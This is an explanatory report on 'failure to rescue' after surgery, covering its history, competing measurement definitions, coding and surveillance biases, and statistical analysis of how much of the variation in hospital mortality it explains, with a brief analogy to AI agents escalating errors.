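# Failure to rescue after surgery, and what it implies for AI agents

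## What failure to rescue means and where the idea came from

Failure to rescue is the death of a patient after a surgical complication that doctors and nurses might have treated. A complication is a harmful event during or after an operation, such as pneumonia, bleeding or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Researchers also use the term for the percentage of patients with complications who die. Death rates differ considerably between hospitals that perform the same operations, and since the early 1990s several researchers have argued that the difference depends less on how often complications occur than on how staff respond to them.

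The reasoning is that many complications are not preventable, but a health system should be able to find and treat them quickly, as Tokareva and Romano (2025) write in *Failure to Rescue*, a primer for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Hospitals still seem to differ a good deal in how well they do this. In *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, a study of 41,506 Swiss patients, Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026) found that the odds of death differed by a factor of 3.1 between the best and worst hospitals, after adjusting for measured patient risks.

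### From the operation to rescue or death

*Failure to Rescue*, the text of a 2012 address at Williams College by the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande, describes a patient called Mrs C. She was 87 and had lost the sight in her left eye, and her doctors suspected a stroke from a blocked artery in the neck. Surgeons opened the artery without trouble. The next day she ate and got out of bed. The day after that she seemed ready to go home, except that she felt constipated and sick. Laxatives didn't help, and her belly grew more painful.

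A resident, a doctor still training as a surgeon, examined her and thought something was wrong. He told her surgeon, who thought he was being alarmist because she had been doing well the day before and he didn't see how neck surgery could affect her stomach. But the surgeon let him order a scan. It showed that her stomach had twisted on itself and moved up into her chest, where an ulcer seemed to have ruptured. Textbooks put the fatality rate at eighty per cent. The team called in another surgeon and had her on an operating table within two hours, and she left the hospital within a week.

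Her rescue took three steps. Recognition is noticing that a patient is deteriorating, as the resident did when he felt her abdomen. Escalation is passing the problem to someone with the authority or skill to deal with it, as the resident did when he went to the surgeon and the surgeon did when he went to a colleague. Response is treating the complication, here with the second operation. Tokareva and Romano give the same sequence as "recognize, relay and react". The order matters, because a free operating theatre could not help Mrs C while everyone believed she was constipated. Escalation nearly failed even though the resident was right, because the surgeon had good reasons to doubt him.

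Tokareva and Romano also describe a case with the opposite outcome. A woman with no other known illness has her uterus removed, and two days later she has difficulty breathing and a racing heart. These are signs of a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. The staff do not recognize them, so they do not order the right tests, treatment comes late, and she dies. The failure-to-rescue rate counts both women in the denominator, as patients with a complication, but only the second, who died, in the numerator. The rate excludes patients who recover without complications.

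The idea that accidents unfold, and that people can interrupt them, came from outside surgery. Tokareva and Romano trace it to theories of industrial accidents and then to anaesthesiology in the late 1980s. David Gaba, an early leader in patient safety in that field, described most anaesthetic accidents as small errors and system failures that interact until the result is serious, with several chances to stop this process along the way. Surgery was a convenient place to study such chances. According to PSNet, AHRQ's patient-safety website, an elective operation is planned and has a typical course of recovery, so staff can anticipate departures from it. Patients admitted with heart failure or pneumonia vary much more, and there is no single normal course to compare them with.

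### Comparing hospitals fairly

Comparing how well hospitals rescue patients requires outcome data from many patients. The American public had little of this data before 1986, when Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, released figures for individual hospitals. Normand and Shahian (2007), in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling*, treat that release as the start of the modern hospital report card.

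Raw death rates are misleading because some hospitals take sicker patients. Risk adjustment statistically corrects for how ill each hospital's patients were before surgery. In an invented example, two hospitals each perform the same operation on 1,000 people, and nationally 1% of low-risk patients and 8% of high-risk patients die after it.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 400 | 900 |
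| High-risk patients | 600 | 100 |
| Expected deaths | 4 + 48 = 52 | 9 + 8 = 17 |
| Actual deaths | 45 | 25 |

On the raw figures Hospital B looks much safer, with a surgical mortality of 2.5% against 4.5%. But Hospital A lost seven fewer patients than the national pattern would predict for people as ill as its own, and Hospital B lost eight more. Adjustment reverses the ranking. (Chance still plays a part. A gap of seven around an expected 52 is about the size that luck alone commonly produces, while a gap of eight around 17 is harder to put down to luck.)

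Real adjustments work the same way but use many more patient characteristics. *Evaluation of the Complication Rate as a Measure of Quality of Care* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 1995), a study of heart bypass surgery, ranked hospitals by the difference between observed and expected events. It used logistic regression to convert each patient's characteristics into a probability of the event, then added up those probabilities over each hospital's patients to get the expected count.

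In *The Risks of Risk Adjustment*, Iezzoni (1997) called risk adjustment essential for comparing outcomes across hospitals, but noted that US report cards used different methods for it. A deeper weakness is that no method can adjust for differences between patients that were never recorded. If Hospital A's patients are frailer than their records show, the model will predict too few deaths, and the excess will look like bad care. A large part of the appeal of failure to rescue is that it should depend less on how ill patients were at admission, so this problem should affect it less.

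### The 1992 study

Death is also rare after most operations, so it can be an insensitive measure of a surgical department's quality. *Postoperative adverse events of common surgical procedures in the Medicare population* (1992) opens with this problem and reports a review of the charts of 8,126 Medicare patients from seven states, which looked for complications that could serve as quality measures instead. This approach fitted the policy of the time and of the years that followed. According to PSNet, efforts to make surgery safer focused largely on reducing preventable complications, and the surgical safety checklist was a later, successful example. Few people had reason to question the underlying assumption that a hospital with fewer complications is a better hospital and that fewer of its patients will die.

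Jeffrey Silber and three colleagues tested something close to that assumption in a paper that the same journal, *Medical Care*, had printed two months earlier. They examined 5,972 Medicare patients who had one of two common elective operations, removal of the gallbladder or removal of prostate tissue through the urethra. For complications they used the term "adverse occurrences", and they calculated three rates:

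- Death rate = number of deaths ÷ number of patients
- Adverse occurrence rate = patients with an adverse occurrence ÷ number of patients
- Failure rate = deaths among patients with an adverse occurrence ÷ patients with an adverse occurrence

If every death follows a recorded complication, the death rate is the complication rate multiplied by the failure-to-rescue rate. Suppose two hospitals each lose 20 of 1,000 patients, a death rate of 2%. The first may have had 200 patients with complications and lost 10% of them, while the second may have had only 50 and lost 40%. The hospitals look equal on death rate, and the second looks much better on complication rate, even though patients who develop complications there are four times as likely to die.

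Silber and colleagues then looked at which patient and hospital characteristics predicted each rate. Both kinds predicted the death rate, while the adverse occurrence rate depended primarily on patient characteristics. Failure to rescue depended more on the hospital and was less influenced by the severity of illness at admission (measured by the MedisGroups score). They concluded that the factors that make a hospital poor at rescue differ from those that make complications or deaths frequent.

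AHRQ's 2007 guide to patient-safety indicators reports that failure to rescue varied with the presence of surgical house staff (doctors in training) and was more common where a lower percentage of anaesthesiologists held board certification, the American specialist qualification. The adverse occurrence rate was not linked to either characteristic. According to AHRQ, the approach rests on the premise that better hospitals are distinguished by preventing more deaths among patients with complications, rather than by having fewer complications.

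The 5,972 patients provide limited evidence, because they had one of two routine, planned operations after which few people die, and the failure rate is calculated only from the smaller group who had a complication. Hospitals with more certified anaesthesiologists presumably differ from others in many other ways, so the result does not single out anaesthesia as the cause. According to the abstract reproduced on Grantome, the aims of the Silber group's next grant included repeating the analysis on a much larger and more diverse set of patients, trying it on more complex surgery and on medical conditions, and looking more closely at hospitals that rank very differently on deaths and on failures.

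AHRQ's guide also slightly overstates the 1992 finding by describing failure to rescue as independent of severity at admission. Silber and colleagues wrote only that severity influenced it less. The difference matters because when AHRQ computed its own version of the rate from hospitals' discharge records, using a fixed list of complications, it found substantial bias without risk adjustment. So the rate may need less correction than mortality does, but it still needs some, and the amount depends on which of several competing definitions one uses.

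### Hospitals or patients?

In *Comparing the Contributions of Groups of Predictors*, Silber, Rosenbaum and Ross (1995) asked whether everything known about the patients, taken together, predicts an outcome such as death better than everything known about the hospitals. This is harder to determine than whether a single characteristic, such as age, predicts death.

Patient characteristics explained more of the variation in 30-day deaths and in complications than hospital characteristics did. For failure to rescue, hospital characteristics mattered relatively more. The sample was larger than in 1992 and covered general surgery, and a different hospital characteristic stood out. AHRQ reports that hospitals with more registered nurses per bed had lower failure-to-rescue rates. Nurses are at the bedside most often, so the finding fits the idea that recognizing complications matters, though well-staffed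 hospitals may also be better equipped in other ways.

The result for 30-day deaths matters as much as the one for rescue. If patients account for more of the variation in mortality than hospitals do, then even perfect rescue would leave large differences in raw death rates. Silber and his colleagues were claiming to know which part of the record is most informative about the hospital, which is narrower than a claim about why surgical patients die.

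Two years later, Silber and colleagues used data from 74,647 general surgery patients to rank 142 hospitals by their adjusted rates of death, complication and failure to rescue. The ranking by deaths correlated only weakly with the ranking by complications, at 0.208 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but correlated at 0.90 with the ranking by failure to rescue. Some of that second correlation is to be expected, because the deaths counted in the failure rate are largely the same deaths counted in the death rate. The weak correlation with complications is more informative, because it means a hospital's low complication rate was a poor guide to the chance of dying there.

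This undercuts only part of the old assumption. A hospital that halves its complications will also halve its deaths if it rescues the remaining patients as well as before. But if it prevents mostly mild complications, the number of deaths may barely change. The early studies compared hospitals with one another and did not follow any hospital as it tried to improve, so they could not show that a dollar spent on rescue saves more lives than a dollar spent on prevention.

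### The idea reaches the public

Gawande told Mrs C's story to the graduating class at Williams College on 3 June 2012, according to the trade site HealthLeaders (*Gawande on failure and rescue*, 2012). *The New Yorker* published it the next day as "Failure and Rescue", as Gawande's list of his articles shows. Andrew Sullivan's political blog, The Dish, republished the central passage in *Failure To Rescue*.

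Gawande admitted in that passage that he was surprised. He had thought the best hospitals were simply better at preventing things from going wrong, until researchers at the University of Michigan found nearly equal complication rates at hospitals with very different death rates. He wrote of the best hospitals, "They didn't fail less. They rescued more." He then applied the idea to the 2010 explosion on a BP oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew saw abnormal pressure readings but took two hours to grasp how serious they were, and nobody sounded a general alarm for twelve minutes after the first explosion. In his view, the worst mistake is to have no plan because one has not accepted that anything is wrong.

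Gawande's oil rig example is an illustration, not evidence, and his wider suggestion that rescue may be the real story of human improvement goes far beyond what anyone had measured in hospitals. In the Williams College text, he also credits the large historical fall in surgical deaths to specialisation, better planning and technology, which reduced the risk of things going wrong. On this account, prevention made surgery safe enough to be routine, and rescue explains much of the remaining difference in deaths between hospitals.

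A similar choice now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gave it the task, and it can make an error at any step. Does preventing every error reduce harm more than making sure someone notices and escalates errors in time to repair the damage?

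## How the rate is measured and what distorts it

Most of the evidence about rescue in hospitals relies on the failure-to-rescue (FTR) rate, which researchers calculate in several ways. They agree on the basic fraction but disagree about which complications to include, how long after surgery a death still counts, and how to count patients who die with no recorded complication.

### Four versions of the rate

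Silber's version is the broadest of the four main ones. His hospital, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, submitted it in 2011 to the National Quality Forum, a US body that reviews and endorses measures of healthcare quality. The Forum's *Measure Evaluation 4.1* gives the details. The denominator contains adults up to the age of 90 who had general, orthopaedic or vascular surgery and then developed any of a long list of complications. It also contains patients who died with no complication on record, because Silber's group assumes they had one that nobody recorded. Their deaths count in the numerator too. This version covers deaths within 30 days of admission, and a companion version that the Forum also reviewed covers only deaths in hospital.

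Needleman and colleagues cut the list to six complications to focus on nursing quality. This leaves patients who die of anything else out of both the numerator and the denominator.

AHRQ then adapted the nursing list for its Patient Safety Indicator 04 (PSI 04), meant to identify deaths that were especially likely to be preventable. An early version added kidney failure, but the 2024 specification, which Schwappach and colleagues applied to Swiss hospitals, omits it and has five groups of complications. Patients qualify if they came in for planned surgery or had their first operation within two days of admission, and only deaths in hospital count.

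The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has the newest version, the Thirty-day Risk-Standardized Death Rate among Surgical Inpatients with Complications. Norwood's *FTR measure flow* (2026), a chart from a firm that advises hospitals on medical coding, lays out the steps. A patient is counted in the denominator if they have a diagnosis from any of 30 categories that was not present on admission, or if they have a procedure from any of five categories that suggests a complication and took place at least a day after the first operation.

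| Version | Denominator | Numerator |
|---|---|---|
| Silber, 30-day | Surgical patients with any of a long list of complications, plus those who die with none recorded | All deaths in that group within 30 days of admission |
| Nursing-sensitive | Patients with pneumonia, shock, cardiac arrest, gastrointestinal bleeding, sepsis or deep vein thrombosis (a clot, usually in the leg) | Deaths among those patients |
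| AHRQ's PSI 04 | Surgical inpatients with a complication from one of five groups: deep vein thrombosis or pulmonary embolism; pneumonia; sepsis; shock or cardiac arrest; gastrointestinal bleeding or acute ulcer | Deaths in hospital among those patients |
| Medicare, 30-day | Medicare patients who had general, orthopaedic or cardiovascular surgery and a complication from 30 diagnosis or 5 procedure categories | Deaths among those patients within 30 days of the first operation |

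The choice of list changes the result a great deal. Silber's group applied three of the definitions to the same 403,679 Medicare patients, who had general surgery in 1,467 hospitals in 1999 and 2000. Of these patients, 46.8% had a complication on Silber's list, 10.8% on the nursing-sensitive list, and 9.7% on AHRQ's list at the time. The shorter lists also miss many deaths. According to the National Quality Forum form, 95% of the patients who died had a complication on Silber's list, compared with 51% on the nursing list and 58.5% on AHRQ's. These figures imply an FTR rate a little over twice as high on the nursing definition as on Silber's, and nearly three times as high on AHRQ's.

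The rate also depends on the period in which deaths are counted. Suppose a patient has a stroke after surgery, goes to a nursing home on day 10 and dies there on day 14. A 30-day measure includes the death, but an in-hospital measure doesn't. The reverse is true if a patient dies in intensive care on day 40. By sending very ill patients elsewhere sooner, a hospital can therefore improve its in-hospital rate without saving anyone. AHRQ's rules exclude patients whom the hospital transfers to another hospital. This stops it from getting credit for their survival, but leaves some of its sickest patients out of the measure.

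Academic researchers' definitions vary even more than those of the official bodies. Wells and colleagues reviewed 295 studies in 2024 and found 131 different complications in use, with a median of 10 per study. *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice* (Varrella, Benzoni and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and reports the same inconsistency across 38 clinical studies from 2019 to 2024. Of those 38, 23.7% did not clearly state the period in which a complication had to occur. The search covered only PubMed and its full-text archive, so it may have missed studies, but a wider search seems unlikely to find more agreement. Published FTR rates range from 1% to more than 40%, according to Schwappach and colleagues, and part of that range comes from differences in definition. A rate of 8% in one paper and 20% in another therefore doesn't show that the first group of hospitals is better at rescue.

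### What American hospitals now report

CMS adopted its 30-day measure in the payment rule for fiscal year 2025, issued on 1 August 2024 (CMS, 2024). The same rule removed PSI 04 from the Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program (Quality Reporting Center, *IQR Program Rule History*). The programme had included some form of PSI 04 since about 2009.

CMS told the Leapfrog Group, which grades American hospitals on safety, that it made the change because PSI 04's denominator mixed patients at very high risk with patients at very low risk, according to Leapfrog's *IPPS FY25 Final Rule Analysis*. In the Swiss figures, about 5% of patients with a clot died, against 29% of those with shock or cardiac arrest, so a hospital that finds and records many clots will have a lower overall rate unless the rate is adjusted for the mix of complications. Leapfrog objected that CMS was dropping PSI 04 without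 another measure of cases at similarly high risk. CMS answered that the new measure reduces the problem of mixed risk. That is hard to accept without evidence, because the new list runs from cardiac events to delirium and pressure sores, which surely differ in how often they kill, so the new measure still depends heavily on risk adjustment.

The new measure's first reporting period ran from July 2023 to June 2025 and affects payments from 1 October 2026 (Murphy, *New CMS claims-based surgical quality measure is in effect; are you ready?*). Public reporting has changed more slowly than the rule. CMS (2025) still included PSI 04 in the reports it sent to hospitals ahead of the autumn 2025 release, and the Leapfrog Group's *Safety Grade Reporting Periods Spring 2026* (2026) lists it among the measures used for that season's grades, with data from July 2022 to June 2024. According to the Quality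 Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Public Reporting Preview Quick Reference Guide* (2026), the patient-safety results due for release in October 2026 cover July 2023 to June 2025, which is also the new measure's first reporting period.

CMS has since changed the measure's short name from FTR to ISCMR, in the rule for fiscal year 2026, and the Quality Reporting Center lists no change to the measure in the 2027 rule. CMS (2026) describes the programme as pay-for-reporting, meaning that a hospital loses a quarter of its annual payment increase if it fails to meet the requirements. A poor FTR rate can harm a hospital's reputation but does not reduce its payment under this programme.

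### When the records change and the care does not

All four versions rely on someone writing the complication down. If a hospital performs 1,000 operations in a year, 200 patients develop complications and 30 of those patients die, the FTR rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. The table shows how the rate changes if the care and the deaths stay the same and only the records differ.

| What the hospital records | Rate if deaths with no recorded complication drop out | Rate under Silber's rule |
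|---|---|---|
| All 200 complications | 30 ÷ 200 = 15% | 30 ÷ 200 = 15% |
| Only 120, including those of all 30 patients who die | 30 ÷ 120 = 25% | 30 ÷ 120 = 25% |
| 190, missing those of 10 patients who die | 20 ÷ 190 = 10.5% | 30 ÷ 200 = 15% |
| 280, after staff look harder and find 80 mild ones | 30 ÷ 280 = 10.7% | 30 ÷ 280 = 10.7% |

The second row shows ordinary under-recording. Staff document the complications of patients who die, because a death attracts attention, but overlook a chest infection that clears up in three days. This makes the hospital look much worse at rescue than it is.

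The third row is more troubling. Ten patients deteriorated so fast, or staff watched them so little, that they died before anyone identified the complication. They are the hospital's clearest failures of recognition, yet a measure that requires a recorded complication leaves them out, and the rate improves. Silber's rule exists for this case and corrects it completely. It does not correct the second or fourth row, where the missing or extra patients all survive.

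Schwappach and colleagues raise the same worry about their own data. Smaller hospitals may fail to detect or report complications, particularly when patients decline quickly and die, while university hospitals may be more likely to code severe ones. Both would make the university hospitals look worse. Across the 61 Swiss hospitals with enough cases to compare, patients with a PSI 04 complication made up 55.1% of all surgical deaths, but the share ranged from 31.1% to 88.9%. Some of that spread must reflect real differences in what patients die of, but at the hospital with the lowest share, PSI 04 leaves out more than two-thirds of the deaths.

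The fourth row describes surveillance bias, in which a hospital that looks harder for complications finds more of them. In 2012, Brooke and colleagues compared US hospitals by their self-reported compliance with recommended safety practices. Schwappach and colleagues summarize the study as finding that better compliance went with more detected complications and lower FTR rates. They take this as a sign that complication rates partly measure how closely staff look, while FTR may better reflect performance.

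The fourth row shows the same pattern with no extra rescue, so that reading is reasonable but not the only one. Finding 80 more mild complications raises the complication rate from 20% to 28% and cuts the FTR rate by almost a third, but the same 30 people die. Only the death rate among everyone who had an operation distinguishes the two explanations. It is 3% in every row because recording can't change it.

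Silber's 1997 ranking of 142 hospitals offers a partial check on whether differences in recording distort the rate. If hospitals differed mainly in how thoroughly they recorded complications, those with high complication rates would tend to have low FTR rates. Silber and his colleagues found a correlation of −0.090 between the complication and FTR rankings, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (P = 0.287), so recording habits probably did not dominate the results. Recording differences could still have had a modest effect, which would be hidden if some hospitals were bad at both prevention and rescue, since that would push the correlation in the positive direction. The data also came from 1991 and 1992 and contained more clinical detail than ordinary billing records, so the finding may not extend to measures built on billing codes. Silber and his colleagues advised using complication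 rates with great caution and never alone.

### Patients who should not be in the count

Another error arises when the complication came before the operation. If someone arrives with pneumonia, has surgery for another problem and dies, the death looks like a failure to rescue unless the coding makes clear that the pneumonia came first. Hospitals that take the sickest emergencies will have more such cases.

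Havranek and colleagues measured this error in 2023 by checking coded data against medical records from nine Swiss hospitals. Of 100 cases that PSI 04 flagged, the records confirmed 82. In two-thirds of the 18 false positives, the event was already present on admission. Results from other reviews vary widely. Schwappach and colleagues cite one from an American trauma centre in which 6 of 11 flagged cases were confirmed, and only one of those six revealed anything the staff could have done better. They also cite a review in which every flagged case was confirmed.

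A figure of 82% is respectable for billing data, but it measures only the accuracy of the flagged cases. Nobody reviewed the records of patients without a flag, so we don't know how many complications the coding missed. The worked example suggests that missed complications can distort the rate as much as false ones.

The Medicare measure excludes complications that the hospital codes as present on admission, so coding staff have real influence over the result. Murphy, in *Make the new CMS quality measure Thirty-Day Risk Standardized Death Rate*, advises them to review the exclusions, ask doctors about unclear notes and get the answers documented. He presents this as the honest alternative to deleting awkward diagnoses, and it is, because sepsis that a patient arrived with should not count as a surgical complication. But a hospital that can afford a thorough coding department will exclude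 more of these patients than one that can't, which will lower its rate without any change in care.

Patients who have chosen to limit their treatment are harder to account for. A do-not-resuscitate order tells staff not to attempt revival if the heart or breathing stops. When a patient with such an order dies, the staff may have done what the patient wanted. Silber's group set the upper age limit at 90 because these orders become more common with age and hospitals did not define patients' do-not-resuscitate status before surgery well enough to adjust for it. The Medicare measure has a similar age limit and also excludes patients who had an order on admission or who came from a hospice. In the worked example, if five of the 30 patients who died had an order on admission, excluding them lowers the rate to 25 ÷ 195, or 12.8%.

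Both solutions have problems. Many patients with an order still want antibiotics for pneumonia, but the exclusion drops them even if they died because nobody noticed the pneumonia. When an 84-year-old woman who had no order on arrival has a severe stroke after surgery and her family, following her wishes, declines a ventilator, her death still counts as a failure to rescue. A hospital that talks frankly with patients about such choices before an operation may therefore have a better rate than one that has the same conversations afterwards.

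### Is it a better measure than the death rate?

The main argument for the FTR rate is that it is less sensitive to how ill patients were at admission, because its denominator includes only patients who have had a complication. These patients resemble one another more than surgical patients in general do, so a flawed risk adjustment distorts the rate less. Silber's group reports fairly stable results even with little adjustment. This account comes from the measure's developers, in an application for its endorsement, and AHRQ found that its narrower version of the measure did need adjustment.

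Silber's group also asks which hospital you would choose if two had the same adjusted death rate but one had more complications. If complications come mostly from patients' own frailty, the hospital with more of them is the better choice, because it kept the death rate down with sicker people. That choice makes no sense if complications come mostly from clumsy surgery, because you would be picking the surgeons who cause more injuries. The argument for the FTR rate depends on complications coming mostly from frailty, and it is weakest where technique varies a lot between surgeons.

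The FTR rate is also at least as good as the death rate at detecting a real difference between two hospitals when their complication rates are equal. Suppose each hospital has 1,000 patients and 200 complications, and 20 patients die in one and 34 in the other. The death rates are 2.0% and 3.4%, and a standard test gives a score of 1.93, just under the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. The FTR rates are 10% and 17%, and the same test gives 2.05, just over the threshold. The gain is small, and Silber's group notes that it can disappear when complication rates differ.

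But a single year's rate is very noisy. When Silber's group split each hospital's patients into two halves and compared the results, the correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. It was this low because the average hospital in the sample had only about 129 patients with complications. At the average rate of 13%, chance alone commonly moves the rate of a hospital that size by about three percentage points either way. Half of the hospitals had rates between 9% and 16%. A patient choosing between a hospital at 11% and one at 14% would learn very little from the figures.

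The FTR rate also largely repeats the information in the death rate. In the same data, the hospital with the higher death rate also had the higher FTR rate in about 91% of pairs, according to the National Quality Forum form. The FTR rate mostly adds an explanation of the deaths, and only occasionally leads to a different judgment of the hospital.

PSI 04 has drawn the sharpest criticism. The National Quality Forum's *Voting Memo* records that an endorsement committee at one point declined to pass it and that its developer asked for reconsideration. A memo from the National Quality Forum (2017) reports that Tufts Medical Center appealed against the indicator's endorsement. Leeds, Kachalia and Haut described it in the title of a 2021 article as "on the brink of obsolescence". One objection, according to Schwappach and colleagues, is that PSI 04 includes bedside procedures such as bronchoscopy,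 in which a doctor passes a camera into the lungs. Doctors other than surgeons often perform these, so it is odd to call the result a measure of surgical quality. Schwappach and colleagues accept the point but think the indicator can still reflect how well a whole hospital notices and treats complications. That seems a fair defence of the idea, but it doesn't help a surgical department that has to answer for another department's deaths.

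In the worked example, the FTR rate rose from 15% to 25% when the hospital failed to record 80 complications in patients who survived. It would have risen just as much if the hospital had prevented those complications. Better prevention of mild complications therefore makes a hospital look worse at rescue, and the FTR rate alone can't distinguish it from careless record-keeping. This is the most serious objection for anyone weighing rescue against prevention. Silber's group recommends publishing the death rate, the complication rate and the FTR rate together. Even then, a fall in recorded complications could reflect either better prevention or poorer recording, and someone has to review the patients' charts to find out whether fewer people were harmed.

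## How much of the variation in surgical mortality it explains

Some patients die after surgery with no complication on record, so a hospital's death rate has two parts. One equation connects them:

M = C × F + (1 − C) × U

M is surgical mortality, C is the complication rate, F is the failure-to-rescue rate, and U is the death rate among patients with no recorded complication. The equation follows from these definitions, so it holds at every hospital.

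*Failure to rescue patients after emergency laparotomy for large bowel perforation* (Peacock, Yanni and colleagues, 2021) covers 6,413 patients in England who had emergency surgery for a hole in the large bowel. Of these, 3,533 had a recorded complication (C = 55.1%), and 857 of those died (F = 24.3%). Another 172 died among the 2,880 patients with no recorded complication (U = 6.0%). Deaths after a recorded complication therefore made up 13.4% of all patients and deaths without one 2.7%, which gives an overall mortality of about 16%.

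When two groups of hospitals have different death rates, the equation divides the difference into parts due to C, F and U. If hospitals differ in mortality mainly because they differ in rescue, the part due to F should be the largest.

### Two studies from 2009

Amir Ghaferi, John Birkmeyer and Justin Dimick did the Michigan research that surprised Gawande, and published two studies in 2009. The first, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, covered 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007 at hospitals that reported to an American College of Surgeons registry. According to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, the study included more than 150 hospitals and only procedures with a death rate above 1%. The second study used Medicare records of six major operations in 2005 and 2006: removal of the pancreas or the oesophagus, repair of an aneurysm (a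 dangerous bulge) in the abdominal aorta, heart bypass, and replacement of the aortic or mitral valve.

Both studies ranked hospitals by risk-adjusted mortality and compared the fifth with the highest mortality to the fifth with the lowest. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates and are approximate, because risk-adjusted rates need not multiply exactly.

| | Registry study, highest-mortality fifth | Registry study, lowest-mortality fifth | Medicare study, highest-mortality fifth | Medicare study, lowest-mortality fifth |
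|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality (M) | 6.9% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Complications (C) | 18.2% | 16.2% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| FTR (F) | 21.4% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 6.8% |
| Deaths after a complication (C × F) | 3.9% | 2.0% | 6.1% | 2.2% |
| All other deaths (M − C × F) | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

The registry figures in the table count only major complications. Including minor ones reverses the order, so that complications are less common at the highest-mortality hospitals (24.6% of patients) than at the lowest-mortality hospitals (26.9%).

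If the worst hospitals in the registry study kept their complication rate of 18.2% but rescued patients as well as the best ones, their deaths after a major complication would fall from 3.9% of all patients to 2.3%. If they instead kept their FTR rate but had as few complications as the best hospitals, those deaths would fall only to 3.5%. The split between the two factors depends on which change comes first, so it is fairer to average the two orders. This average attributes about 82% of the gap in deaths after a complication to FTR and the other 18% to the complication rate. The same calculation for the Medicare study attributes about 89% to FTR. Both splits were calculated for this report and don't appear in the papers.

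These percentages leave out the last row of the table. In the registry study, total mortality differed by 3.4 percentage points between the worst and best hospitals. Patients with a major complication accounted for 1.9 of those points, and patients with none on record accounted for the other 1.5, nearly half. The risk of death for patients with none on record was about 3.7% at the worst hospitals and 1.8% at the best, a larger ratio than for FTR. Some of these patients had minor complications. Others may have had unrecorded major ones, or may have been sicker from the start than the risk adjustment allowed for.

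FTR accounts for about 45% of the whole mortality gap in the registry study and 68% in the Medicare study. It is still the largest identifiable part, several times larger than the complication rate's share, which is about a tenth in both studies. But the common summary that hospitals have similar complication rates and differ only in rescue leaves out a large group of deaths.

### Ranking hospitals by the deaths one wants to explain

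Both studies ranked hospitals by deaths and then compared their FTR rates, which have deaths in the numerator. If a hospital loses five more patients than usual by chance, it moves toward the bottom of the ranking. Its FTR rate also rises if those patients had complications, but its complication rate stays the same. So some of the pattern in the table would appear even if every hospital were equally good.

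It is possible to work out how much. Take a set of identical hospitals, each with n patients, a complication rate of 17% and an FTR rate of 15%, close to the averages in the registry study. Chance alone will make their recorded rates differ. The relative variance of a rate is its variance divided by the square of its average, and for the two rates it is:

- Complication rate: (1 − C) / (nC)
- FTR rate: (1 − F) / (nCF)

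The relative variance of C × F is roughly the sum of the relative variances of C and F. Multiplying both by nC leaves 0.83 for complications and 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.67 for FTR. FTR therefore accounts for 5.67 / 6.50, or about 87%, of the variation, even though these hospitals do not differ at all. The number of patients cancels out, so bigger hospitals would have less variation but the same split.

FTR accounts for so much of the variation in mortality because deaths are rarer than complications. A hospital with 500 surgical patients would expect 85 of them to have complications, give or take 8, a margin of about 10%. It would expect about 13 of those 85 to die, give or take 3, a margin of about 26%.

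With the averages from the Medicare study, failure to rescue would account for about 92% of the variation in mortality by chance alone. The shares calculated from the actual results were lower, at 82% and 89%, so they do not by themselves show that hospitals differ in rescue.

The key question is how much of the mortality gap was due to luck. If the 84,730 patients in the registry study had been spread evenly over 150 hospitals, each would have had 565. With an average mortality of 5%, luck alone would give the hospitals' death rates a standard deviation of 0.92 points. If the hospitals were then ranked by death rate, the worst fifth would average 2.8 standard deviations above the best fifth. The next table compares the gaps expected from luck alone with the ones the researchers found.

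| Gap between the highest- and lowest-mortality fifths | Found | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 3.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Major complications | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| FTR | 8.9 points | 6.9 points |

All three gaps are larger than luck alone would produce, so the hospitals probably did differ, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the hospitals are the same size and that their death rates have not been corrected for small numbers. This correction pulls each hospital's rate toward the average, more strongly if the hospital has few patients. Where published rates already include it, luck accounts for less of the gap. A small P value for the difference in FTR does not establish that the hospitals truly differed, because the usual test assumes that nobody looked at the deaths when forming the groups.

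Later work on the same registry gives a reason to take the objection seriously, because it found that mortality is one of the noisiest measures for ranking hospitals. *A comprehensive evaluation of statistical reliability in ACS NSQIP profiling models* rates reliability from 0, where apparent differences between hospitals are all noise, to 1, where they are all real. In the registry's broader models, average reliability was above 0.40, the level the study treats as acceptable, for every outcome except mortality. For complications across all operations, 98% of hospitals reached that level, but none did for deaths after removal of the pancreas.

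Shared deaths also inflate the 0.90 correlation in Silber's 1997 ranking. His group found a correlation of 0.32 between two halves of each hospital's patients, which shared deaths can't inflate because the halves have no deaths in common. This suggests that hospitals really do differ in rescue.

### Grouping hospitals by volume instead

A better test sorts hospitals by something other than deaths. In *Hospital Volume and Failure to Rescue With High-risk Surgery* (2011), Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick studied 37,865 Medicare patients who had all or part of the stomach, pancreas or oesophagus removed for cancer between 2005 and 2007. They divided the hospitals into five groups by how often they did each operation. The lowest group averaged no more than about two of each operation a year, while the highest averaged more than 11 for the stomach, 15 for the oesophagus or 27 for the pancreas.

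Bad luck can't put a hospital in the low-volume group as it can in the high-mortality group. A bad reputation might, if doctors send their patients elsewhere, but that takes time. Sorting by volume still gave results very similar to the earlier ones. Complication rates were 42.7% at the lowest-volume hospitals and 38.9% at the highest, while FTR rates were 30.3% and 13.1%. By the same calculation as before, FTR accounts for about 89% of the gap in deaths after a complication. This is the strongest answer to the objection, because sorting by volume removes the bias towards FTR.

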